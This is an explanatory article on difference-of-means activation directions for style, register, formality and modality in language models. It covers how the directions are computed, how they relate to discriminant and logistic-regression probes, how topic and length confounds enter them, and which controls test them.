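# Difference-of-means directions for style, register and modality in language models

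## What are style, register and modality, and how could they show up inside a language model?

A language model takes in text and scores every candidate for the next piece of text. As it does this, it computes long lists of numbers, and simple arithmetic on those numbers can reveal some properties of the text. One of the simplest tools for this is a difference-of-means direction. A researcher might run the model on formal and casual texts, average the internal numbers over each group, and subtract the casual average from the formal one. The researcher can use the resulting list of numbers to estimate how formal a new text is. Adding it to the model's internal numbers while the model writes may also make the writing more formal.

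Researchers usually give truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as examples of properties they handle this way, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists all three. Style, register and modality are less obvious candidates. They concern how a text says something, what kind of event it describes, or what medium it comes in, and a model doesn't necessarily represent any of these as a single quantity.

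### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The sentence "I'll see him tomorrow" would likely become "I", "'ll", "see", "him" and "tomorrow", though the split varies between models. For each token, the model then looks up a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers (several thousand in a mid-sized model).

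From then on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a shared memory for all the layers. A layer reads the vectors at this position and at earlier ones, computes something from them, and adds the result:

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. In the early layers, the activation for "him" encodes little more than which word it is. In later layers, it might also encode that "him" is the object of "see", or that the sentence is about a plan. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. After "I'll see him", the high scores might go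 to "tomorrow", "later" and "soon". The model picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Style isn't an explicit part of this procedure, but good scores depend on it. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad observe that "ok, see ya later" is an unsurprising end to a conversation but an almost inconceivable end to a textbook. A model that predicts both kinds of text well has to give "ya" a reasonable score in the conversation and a very low one in the textbook, so its activations must differ somewhere in a way that tracks register. This is a reason to expect the activations to contain information about register, but not to expect that information in any particular form. The model could in principle use thousands of separate rules for individual words.

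### Directions, probes and steering

The form that researchers usually assume is linear. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept that is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is the activation and each c stands for one concept. On this picture the activation for a word in a solicitor's letter would contain a vector for the word, one for the topic of law and, perhaps, one for formality. Each of these vectors points in some direction in the space of possible activations, and "more formal" would mean "further along the formality direction". One activation can score high on several directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Matterhorn as its example, which would score high on tallness, symmetry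 and peak together.

Even if the picture is broadly right, a model has to represent far more attributes than its activations have dimensions. Their directions therefore overlap, according to the superposition hypothesis as summarised in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), so moving along one also means moving somewhat along others. Some attributes also need more than one direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the examples of the days of the week and the months, which form a circle and so take up two dimensions. Formality sounds like a single scale, but register as a whole doesn't, because it includes kinds of language as different as sermons, text messages and lab reports.

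A researcher can use a direction v for probing or steering. A probe is a rule that extracts an attribute from an activation h. The simplest probe multiplies h and v number by number and adds up the products, and a high total counts as "formal". Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model generates text, where α sets the strength of the change.

Yao and colleagues explain why the claim that a probe can read a property from a model is separate from the claim that a steering vector can change it. Suppose someone rewrites the model so that one of its internal numbers is ten times larger and everything downstream compensates, leaving the model's behavior unchanged. A steering vector now needs a value ten times larger in that place to have the same effect, whereas a probe needs a weight ten times smaller to give the same reading. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they rescale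 differently, and a vector that is excellent for one job may be mediocre at the other.

An older worry about probes is that they can detect information, such as a trace of formality, that no later layer uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers found many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. They urge care about what to conclude from the presence of information alone. Steering helps somewhat, because if steering along a direction changes the writing, later layers do respond to that direction.

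The method grew out of word vectors, an earlier technique that gave every word one fixed list of numbers. The difference between the vectors for "men" and "women" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", a pattern that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) traces to work from 2013. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied subtraction to the activations of a running model. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations on one prompt, such as "Hate", from those on a contrasting prompt, such as "Love", and adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. With only one pair, the result also reflects any other differences between the two prompts. Later that year, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) used averages over whole datasets instead,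 subtracting the mean activation on a sample of training text from the mean on the target texts. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) calls the difference of means the most widely used way to compute a steering vector.

### Style, register and formality

Linguists use these words more strictly than engineers do. Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language associated with a situation of use. It can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of medical papers. They describe a register by its situation, its frequent linguistic features, and the functions that connect the two. For example, conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because people talking to each other need them, while a news reporter, who addresses nobody in particular, needs them much less. When Biber and Conrad analyze style, they look at the same sort of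 features but explain them by the tastes of an author or a period.

Work on language models seldom follows this usage. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, note that their field uses "style" for general attributes of text, including sentiment, which is arguably content, and formality, which is closer to register. A paper about "style vectors" may therefore concern any of these, and the texts used to compute the vector are a better guide to what it represents than its name.

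Formality is the scale from casual to formal wording, one dimension of register among several. Heylighen and Dewaele, in *Formality of language*, split it in two. Surface formality is attention to form for the sake of convention. Deep formality is the avoidance of ambiguity: a formal text spells out what a casual one leaves to context. Their example is one message in two versions:

- Casual: "I'll see him tomorrow."
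- Formal: "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999."

A reader who knows who is speaking, about whom and on what day gets the same information from both sentences, but a reader without that context learns much more from the second.

This definition leads to a measurement. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles are more frequent in formal text, and pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections in casual text. Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, turn that into a score, with each frequency as a percentage of all words:

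F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Their samples of spoken Dutch score between 38.7 and 44.1, novels 52.5, scientific texts 65.7 and newspapers 68.1. These scores reflect differences of degree. Nouns make up about 10% of the words in the least formal sample and 26% in the newspapers, while pronouns fall from about 17% to 6%.

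The casual message above scores 0, since every word in it is a pronoun, a verb or an adverb. The formal one scores 70, because its ten words include five nouns, one preposition and two verbs. These scores only illustrate the calculation. The documentation for *formality*, software that computes the score, quotes the inventors' warning that a sample needs a few hundred words to be even minimally reliable. The score also misses surface formality almost completely: "I shall see him tomorrow" and "I'm gonna see him tomorrow" both score 0, though the first is clearly more formal.

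### The two senses of modality

"Modality" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and both have produced vectors that carry the name.

In philosophy and linguistics, modality concerns modal status, or whether something could, could not or must be the case. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, use four modal categories, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable. Using snow is improbable but possible. Using fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature. "Chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable because it would make no sense in any world, whatever its physics. The last two categories differ in more than likelihood. In the experiments of *Shades of Zero* (2025), people gave impossible and inconceivable events about the same near-zero likelihood but still told them apart.

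In machine learning, a modality is usually the medium in which content enters or leaves a model, such as text, image or speech. A model can receive the same paragraph as tokens or as a photograph of a page. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models which accept both often give different answers to the two versions, and frequently worse ones to the picture. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) studied models that represent images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They subtracted the average caption vector from the average image vector, and between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared length of the difference lay along the main axis of variation in the combined data. These models produce one vector for each whole image or caption and write no text, so the result is at best suggestive for the activations of a language model.

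Channel also overlaps with register. Biber and Conrad count whether a text is spoken or written as one of the circumstances that define its register, so a direction from speech transcripts to written prose would be both a channel direction and a register direction.

### Why these attributes are harder to study than emotions or topics

Register rarely shows in individual words the way beekeeping does in "hive" and "honey", or anger often does in insults and words for anger. According to Biber and Conrad, very few registers have words or constructions of their own. Conversation and news reports, for example, both use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. The University of Bamberg's *Register* page adds that the proportion of a single feature is not a reliable sign of register either, and that one has to look at which features occur together. A formal letter therefore need not contain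 any token that is formal by itself, and the activation for one token may show very little. Averages over many tokens suit register better, which is one argument for the difference of means.

Modal status is hard to find for another reason. "Fire" and "drink" are both ordinary words, and only their combination is impossible. A model has to work out what the sentence describes before its activations can represent whether that is possible.

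Researchers often interpret a direction by listing the vocabulary tokens it favours. This is harder when the feature has no name that could appear in the list. The list for a sadness direction might include "sad" or "tears". The word "formal" exists, but people writing formally seldom use it, so the list for a formality direction may contain only slightly stiff words, which are much easier to over-interpret.

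The most serious difficulty is that register is correlated with topic and genre, and collecting more data does not by itself remove the correlation. Topic is one of the circumstances that shape the choice of register, according to the University of Bamberg page. Legal letters are formal and about law, while chat messages are casual and tend to be about everyday matters. Even the two versions of Karen Jones's message, written to differ only in formality, have different content, since only one includes two people's names and a date. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes difference-of-means vectors as entangled, with several concepts inside a single direction. If a researcher subtracts the chat average from the legal average, the result will contain law as well as formality, and the researcher can't tell from the subtraction how much of each it contains.

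## How is a difference-of-means direction computed, and what does it measure?

A simple subtraction produces a difference-of-means direction. The result depends mostly on which texts, layer and token positions the researcher chooses beforehand.

### The recipe

The researcher starts with a contrast set, for example 200 formal emails and 200 casual ones, then runs the model on each email and records the activations. In a model with 32 layers, a 100-token email yields 3,200 activation vectors, one per token at each layer, which the researcher has to reduce to a single vector.

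Researchers mostly choose the layer empirically. They often copy a layer that worked in earlier studies, or compute a direction at every layer and keep the one that best separates texts outside the contrast set. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared the layers of two small Qwen2.5 models in this way and chose layers 14 and 18. They treat their validation scores as descriptive only, because they used the same scores to choose the layers.

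One common choice of token position is the last token, whose activation can draw on the entire text. This suits properties such as truth or modal status, which the model often can't determine before the sentence ends. Another common choice, better suited to register, is to average activations over all tokens.

These choices can change the direction a great deal. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviors of a chat model using seven types of prompt. For some types, they appended an answer to the question and recorded the activation at the answer token. For others, they put an instruction or a few examples before the question and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they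 are at right angles. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. So two researchers who report "the formality direction" of the same model may have quite different vectors.

Once every text has a single vector, the researcher averages over each group and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean over the formal emails and μ₋ the mean over the casual ones. To score a new text, the researcher computes its vector h in the same way, subtracts the midpoint m = (μ₊ + μ₋)/2, and projects the remainder onto v:

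score = (h − m) · v

A positive score counts as formal and a negative one as casual. The threshold of zero lies halfway between the two means, which is reasonable if the groups are equally common and vary by about the same amount.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a formal mean of (4, 2) and a casual mean of (2, 1). Then v is (2, 1) and the midpoint is (3, 1.5). A new email at (4, 1) scores 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which counts as formal. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, rescales these scores so that the two means lie at −1 and +1. On that scale the email is at 0.6, a little over halfway from the midpoint to the formal mean.

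Some researchers then scale v to length 1, which makes steering strengths easier to compare. But adding v at its original length to the activations of all the casual texts moves their mean exactly onto the formal mean.

A few hundred texts are usually enough to compute a stable direction. For most of the 36 behaviors in Braun's thesis, vectors from random subsets of 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs. This somewhat overstates the stability, since each subset is drawn from the same 500 pairs.

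### Pairs, many classes and the baseline

Researchers often use matched pairs, such as one message in a formal and a casual version, and average the differences within the pairs. This gives the same vector as before, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ bᵢ

Paired texts help because both groups then cover the same topics, so the topics' contributions to the two means largely cancel. Shuffling which texts are paired together would not change the difference between the means.

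With more than two classes, the researcher needs a baseline to subtract. Khan and colleagues had texts for eight emotions, and from each emotion's mean they subtracted the average of the other seven means. Someone with a collection of sermons, text messages and lab reports could do the same for each register. An alternative is to subtract the grand mean, which is the average over all classes, including the one in question. If there are K classes and each has equal weight, then

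μₖ − mean of the other classes = K/(K − 1) × (μₖ − grand mean)

so both baselines give the same direction, and only the length differs (by a factor of 8/7 for eight classes).

The choice of other classes in the collection matters much more. A sermon direction computed against text messages and lab reports represents how sermons differ from those two, and it would change if the researcher replaced the lab reports with political speeches. Mean-centring, which subtracts the mean over a broad sample of text, makes the baseline less arbitrary. Directions computed within one collection also add up to zero before any rescaling, so the eight emotion vectors of Khan and colleagues span at most seven dimensions.

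### A full example: vectors from generated stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the difference-of-means method to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They note that similar methods could extract many other kinds of concepts, so their procedure might be adapted to style and register.

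The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write the contrast set. For each emotion, it wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence, which gave 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. For 30 of the emotions, they checked ten stories by hand.

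They recorded the residual stream at each layer and averaged it over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. For each emotion, they averaged the results over all its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the topics should mostly cancel, as they do with matched pairs. Most of the published results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

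The researchers found that properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores along these vectors. To reduce this, they had the model write emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and computed the principal components of its activations on them. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. The researchers took as many of the leading components as they needed to explain 50% of the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them:

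v′ = v − (u₁ · v) u₁ − … − (uₖ · v) uₖ

where each u is a component of length 1. The reasoning is that whatever varies in emotionless text can't be emotion.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this step smoothed some fluctuations from token to token, but the raw vectors led to the same qualitative findings. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that some confounds from the stories remain in the cleaned vectors.

The effect was much larger in the Qwen models. Khan and colleagues measured how well each vector distinguished its own emotion from the others using AUROC, the probability that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). Removing the neutral components raised the average AUROC across layers and emotions from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. At the layers they chose, a single component accounted for more than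 99% of the variance in neutral text. If a raw vector overlaps even modestly with such a component, its scores will mostly reflect that component.

The component also affected steering. Khan and colleagues combined their emotion vectors into one direction from negative to positive emotions. At equal lengths, the raw version shifted the model's sentiment judgments less than the strongest of 50 random directions, while the cleaned version shifted them more than all 50. But cleaning did not consistently help when they trained a classifier to predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores. On tweets, the smaller model's raw scores gave 88.7% accuracy and its cleaned scores 88.0%. The classifier can probably weight the eight scores so that the unwanted component cancels without cleaning.

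Removing neutral components is riskier for register than for emotion. The neutral dialogues of Sofroniew and colleagues mix programming help, factual questions and how-to advice, which plausibly differ in register. Removing the main components of these dialogues from a formality vector might therefore remove some of the formality too. Neutral texts for a formality vector would need to vary in topic and length but keep the same register.

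### Why the best classifier points elsewhere

*Selective Steering* (2026) describes the difference of means as the direction that "maximally separates the two classes". This is true only if separation is measured by the distance between the two class means. This distance doesn't reflect how widely the texts scatter around those means, which also determines how hard they are to classify.

Suppose again that activations have two numbers, and that the formal and casual means differ by v = (1, 0). Formal texts are one unit higher on the first number and, on average, no different on the second. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so the groups share the covariance matrix

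Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

For instance, the second number might track text length, and longer texts might also have a higher first number. Along v, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1, so the separation is 1.0 standard deviations.

Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936, maximises the squared distance between the projected means divided by the variance within the groups. The solution is

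w = Σ⁻¹v = (1/0.36) × (1, −0.8) ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

Along w, the means are w · v ≈ 2.78 apart. The variance is also about 2.78, so the standard deviation is about 1.67 and the means are 2.78/1.67 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed and the same size, the share of texts on the correct side of the midpoint rises from 69% to 80%.

The improvement comes entirely from the second number, even though its average is the same in both groups. You can use a text's length to estimate how much of its first number comes from length, then subtract that part. The remainder, the first number minus 0.8 times the second, still differs by 1 on average between the groups, but its standard deviation is only 0.6.

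This makes w better for classifying texts, but w doesn't describe formal texts, which in this example aren't any shorter than casual ones. Adding v to the casual activations moves their mean onto the formal mean. Adding (1, −0.8), which is w rescaled to have the same effect on the first number, would also lower the second number by 0.8, so the shifted mean would match neither group's mean. The difference of means measures how the groups differ on average, while the discriminant direction is chosen to tell them apart given everything else that varies.

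Two other common methods fit into the same example:

| Method | What it optimises | Direction in the example | Separation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Distance between the means | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Distance between the means relative to the spread | (2.78, −2.22) | 1.67 |
| Logistic regression | Fit of the predicted labels | Same as discriminant analysis, with unlimited data | 1.67 |
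| First principal component | Total variance | (0.76, 0.65) | 0.57 |

Logistic regression is the usual way to train a linear probe. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), when the groups are normally distributed with a shared covariance and the data are unlimited, it gives the same direction as discriminant analysis, and no other score has a higher AUROC. The first principal component does worst here because it ignores the labels and mostly follows the correlation between the two numbers, which is unrelated to formality.

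Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark use a similar example to argue against logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Suppose a model represents truth along one direction, and statements also vary along a second direction that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression then finds a direction tilted away from the second one and misses the truth direction, while the difference of means recovers it. Marks and Tegmark call the resulting probe a mass-mean probe. They add a version that uses the inverse covariance, as in w, to classify data that resemble the training data. In their experiments, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as other probes, including on new kinds of statements, and the mass-mean directions had more causal influence on the model's outputs.

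*MURANO* (2026), a software framework for such experiments, closely reproduced the steering result. Adding the truth direction to false statements had an effect of 0.88, compared with 0.85 in the original, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.97. Probe accuracies matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

In real models, the logistic regression direction and the difference of means are sometimes almost the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports their average cosine similarities. For compassion, they were 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, they were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, and the paper attributes the lower value to a larger overlap between the two groups in Qwen. The two directions in the worked example have a similarity of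 0.78, which is close to the Qwen value for honesty.

Researchers can also choose a direction in between. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* considers the family

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the discriminant direction, and as λ grows it approaches the difference of means. In the example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.4) and a separation of about 1.39. Removing neutral components is a blunter version of the same correction. Discriminant analysis shrinks the parts of v along which the activations vary most, whereas the removal deletes them completely.

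The covariance is hard to use without some correction of this kind. An activation in Llama 2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so Σ has over eight million distinct entries, and a few hundred texts can't determine them. In Braun's thesis, the two groups for hard-to-steer behaviors overlapped heavily along the difference of means but not at all along the discriminant direction. This lack of overlap is weak evidence about the model, because Braun fitted the discriminant direction to the same 1,000 activations that were then projected onto it. In 4,096 dimensions, some linear rule will almost always split 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels. The difference of means is much less prone to overfitting because it requires only two averages.

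This simple method can miss large differences within individual pairs because they can cancel in the mean, as *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) points out in a study of a neural network for particle physics. If formality raised some number in letters and lowered it by the same amount in speeches, v would not show the change.

### The worst-case argument for editing with the difference of means

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) uses the discriminant direction for steering, with Σ⁻¹v in place of v. Nora Belrose gave the main theoretical argument for the plain difference in a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI. She proved that it is the safest choice when one doesn't know how the model represents the concept.

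The model may have its own version of formality, which needn't match the researcher's labels exactly. Belrose assumes that this version is a linear function of the activation,

η(h) = β · h + α

with β unknown. She also assumes that η predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than the best constant guess. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, where the loss has to be convex, must not rise with η on formal texts, and must not fall with η on casual ones. Most losses used for classification meet these conditions. An edit adds a multiple of some vector u of length 1 to the activation, and it succeeds if η moves in the intended direction.

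The proof first shows that β · v must be positive. If it were zero or negative, η would on average be no higher for formal texts than for casual ones, and with a convex loss such a function can't have a lower loss than a constant guess. Adding v therefore raises η for every β that the assumptions allow. Conversely, any β with β · v > 0 meets the assumptions after suitable rescaling. So if u points in any direction other than that of v, adding u lowers η for some permitted β, which means that v has the best worst case. A later EleutherAI post derives a similar result for erasing a concept.

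If β is (0.1, 1) in the worked example, adding v = (1, 0) raises η by 0.1, whereas adding the discriminant direction (2.78, −2.22) lowers it by about 1.94. If β instead equals the discriminant direction, a step along that direction raises η by 28% more than a step of the same length along v. The difference of means is the cautious choice for someone who doesn't know β and so can't use it directly.

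How much the theorem matters depends on whether models use functions close to the worst case. A function with β = (0.1, 1) barely beats guessing, and it's unclear whether models rely on anything like it. The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the change in η, and the size can be arbitrarily small. A higher η doesn't necessarily make the writing more formal, because η is only one function of the activations at one layer, and later layers may use the edited activations differently.

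The theorem also applies to functions that the researcher does not want to change. If the formal texts in a contrast set are mostly legal documents, a linear function that detects legal topics will predict the labels "formal" and "casual" better than chance, so adding v is guaranteed to increase that function's output.

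## How can a register direction be told apart from a topic or word-choice direction?

An unwanted topic distorts a formality direction more if its frequency differs more between the two groups of texts and if it changes the activations more strongly.

### How a topic enters the mean

Suppose 80% of the formal texts and 30% of the casual ones are about business. Let f be the shift in the activations from casual to formal wording on the same topic, and let t be the shift from other topics to business in the same wording. If the two shifts simply add up, the group means are

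μ₊ = b + f + 0.8t

μ₋ = b + 0.3t

where b is the mean activation for casual texts on other topics. The difference is v = f + 0.5t, so it contains the whole formality shift and half of the topic shift.

Half of a topic shift can outweigh a whole formality shift, because topics may change activations far more than formality does. Suppose t is four times as long as f and perpendicular to it. If f has length 1, then 0.5t has length 2, and v has length √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. The cosine similarity of v with the true formality direction is 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45, and with the business direction it is 2/2.24 ≈ 0.89.

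Scoring texts against the midpoint of the two means, as in the previous section, gives these results if nothing else varies:

| Text | Score along v |
|---|---|
| Formal, about business | +4.1 |
| Casual, about business | +3.1 |
| Formal, on another topic | −3.9 |
| Casual, on another topic | −4.9 |

This rule labels every business text formal and every other text casual. It still classifies 80% of the formal texts and 70% of the casual ones correctly, or 75% overall if the groups are the same size. New texts with the same mix of topics would give 75% again, so an ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal the problem. A test on paraphrases wouldn't reveal it either, because a formal text always scores 1 higher than a casual text on the same topic, so v would rank the more formal paraphrase higher every time.

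More generally, if the topic's share differs by d between the groups and the topic shift is r times as long as the formality shift, the similarity with the true direction is

cos = 1/√(1 + (d × r)²)

With r = 4, the business shares have to be within about 12 percentage points of each other for the similarity to exceed 0.9.

Text length, like topic, can be mistaken for the feature a direction is meant to capture. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) computed sentiment directions from pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They also computed a length direction by contrasting the pairs above and below the median word count. For Yoruba in a model called AfroLlama, with activations averaged over all tokens, they looked for the layer where sentiment directions from separate halves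 of the data agreed best. Agreement at that layer was high, at 0.943, but the sentiment direction there had a similarity of 0.997 with the length direction. Formality directions are at least as prone to this problem, because formal text often spells out context and so uses more words. The formal version of Karen Jones's message is more than twice as long as the casual one.

### Better contrast sets

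The simplest remedy is to give each topic the same share of both groups, so that d = 0. This works only for topics the researcher has identified and labelled. Removing neutral components can also help if the neutral texts vary in the unwanted topic.

Paraphrase pairs control for topic more thoroughly, because the researcher doesn't need to list the topics. But the two versions can still differ in other ways. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) mentions length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as differences that can end up in a steering vector.

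Word choice is harder to separate from register because it is part of formality. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures formal register through features that include Latinate vocabulary, word length and nominalisation (using "decision" where a casual speaker might say "decide"). Balancing all of these across the contrast would remove much of the formality. A better test is whether the direction responds to anything besides individual words. Researchers can check this by using the same word on both sides of the contrast and letting the context determine its register, or by testing the direction on sentences with formal grammar but ordinary vocabulary.

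A difference-of-means vector can also reflect who wrote the texts. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), the simplest style vector for a user is the mean difference between the user's texts and style-neutral ones. If a language model writes the neutral versions in a design like this, the vector will also contain whatever distinguishes people's writing from the model's.

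Said and colleagues found some evidence that the origin of the texts affects the direction. They compared sentiment directions from native Hausa and Yoruba writing with directions from translated English messages. The median similarity was 0.338 for human translations and 0.398 for machine translations. For native texts that a machine had translated into English and back, it was 0.756. Part of the gap is probably noise, because the human translations also gave the least reproducible directions in 14 of 15 cases. Still, a direction computed from translated or generated text may not apply to natural writing.

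In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) tried to make paraphrases that change a single aspect of style. They prompted a model to rewrite an author's text with, for instance, the opposite tone or structure while keeping the meaning. They then averaged the differences between text in the author's style and four such paraphrases per aspect. Tone and vocabulary were fairly easy to isolate. Changes to structure or perspective tended to bring other changes with them, which fits the linguists' view that the features of a register occur together.

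The directions for the different aspects also shared a large component, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a backbone of authorship. But each direction subtracts paraphrases written by a model, so the shared component could instead reflect how that model paraphrases. Having the model write both sides of each contrast would separate the two explanations.

### Checks on a finished direction

No contrast set is perfect, so the researcher also has to test the direction that comes out of it. The usual controls rule out different things:

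| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pairs | Different content in the two groups | Length, particular words, who wrote each version |
| Balanced topics | The topics the researcher balanced | All other topics |
| Tests on new topics and genres | Cues peculiar to the contrast set | Cues that accompany formality everywhere, such as length |
| Shuffled labels | Results that any split of the same texts would give | Every real difference between the groups, including topic |
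| Random directions | Effects that any change of the same size would have | Effects of a topic inside the direction |

Tests on new topics are the most useful of these for the business example. If half of the business texts and half of the other texts in the new test set are formal, the accuracy of v falls from 75% to 50%. Yang and Carpuat built test sets that would suit this, although they used them to study rewriting by prompting. In one set, every author's posts come from the same Reddit forum, while in another, each author's posts come from at least 13. A style direction that separates authors only when they write in different forums is probably tracking what they write about.

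A test with shuffled labels is weak evidence that a direction represents register rather than topic. The researcher assigns the labels "formal" and "casual" at random, recomputes the direction many times, and checks whether the real labels give a stronger result. But shuffling also spreads the business texts evenly over the two groups, so the real direction in the example would easily beat the shuffled ones, mostly because of its topic component. Shuffling labels only among texts on the same topic would be a better test. The shuffled groups would still contain 80% and 30% business texts, so the real labels would have to capture a difference beyond topic to give a stronger result.

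Random directions are a weak comparison for a register direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents, so a register direction can easily outperform it. A topic direction of the same length would be a stricter comparison.

Probe accuracy should also be compared with a realistic baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, trained a classifier only on basic facts about each example, such as the type of constraint involved. This classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. The best probe on the activations reached 0.97, which is 47 points above chance but only 17 points above the classifier. For formality, a fair baseline would be a classifier given each text's topic, length and average word length.

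Said and colleagues tested whether a different sample of texts would give the same direction. They split their topics into two halves, computed a direction from each, and measured the similarity between the two directions, averaging over 100 splits. No topic appeared in both halves, so shared topics couldn't inflate the result. With last-token activations, the similarity was between 0.737 and 0.870 for English, but only between 0.101 and 0.399 for Yoruba. Both ranges are much lower than the values above 0.95 in Braun's thesis, where the subsets came from the same pool of pairs and contained 150 pairs each, compared with only about 30 in each half here.

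Classification can work even when the direction is unstable. In one of the Gemma models, the Yoruba directions had an agreement of 0.101, yet a logistic regression probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of the messages correctly. Difference-of-means directions were more stable than those from logistic regression, with better agreement across halves in all 23 comparisons. For English and Hausa, averaging over tokens gave less agreement than using the last token. This counts somewhat against averaging, but it may not hold for register in longer texts, since the messages were short and the attribute was sentiment.

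Successful steering doesn't identify a unique style direction either. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares manually computed vectors for an author's style with vectors predicted by a trained network. Both methods reached comparable style accuracy, but the average similarity between their vectors was between −0.03 and −0.05, which means they were nearly perpendicular, about what one would expect of unrelated vectors.

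### An early attempt with seven pairs

In *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) computed directions for complexity, formality and figurativeness from only seven pairs each. They adapted a method for ranking adjectives by intensity, which subtracts the vector for "good" from the vector for "awesome". Their formality pairs include "yeah" and "yes", "ten years" and "decade", and "my dad" and "father". The formality direction is the average of the seven differences.

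The seven pairs are quite rough. One has "jesus" as the formal counterpart of "my gosh", and in five the casual side has more words.

To test the directions, the researchers took pairs of texts with similar meanings and asked which was more complex, more formal or more figurative. They computed the cosine similarity of each token's vector with the direction, averaged over the tokens, and chose the text with the higher average. They did this with two kinds of vectors. Static vectors are word vectors such as GloVe and fastText, while contextual vectors come from transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. The baseline simply assumed that rarer words are more complex, more formal and more figurative. Accuracies are in percent, and chance is close to 50:

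| Test | Word frequency | Best static vectors | Best contextual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, words and phrases | 83.2 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Complexity, sentences | 51.0 | 60.0 | 76.5 |
| Formality, words and phrases | 61.0 | 76.8 | 68.7 |
| Formality, sentences | 41.4 | 82.8 | 86.7 |
| Figurativeness, sentences | 49.7 | 54.3 | 72.9 |

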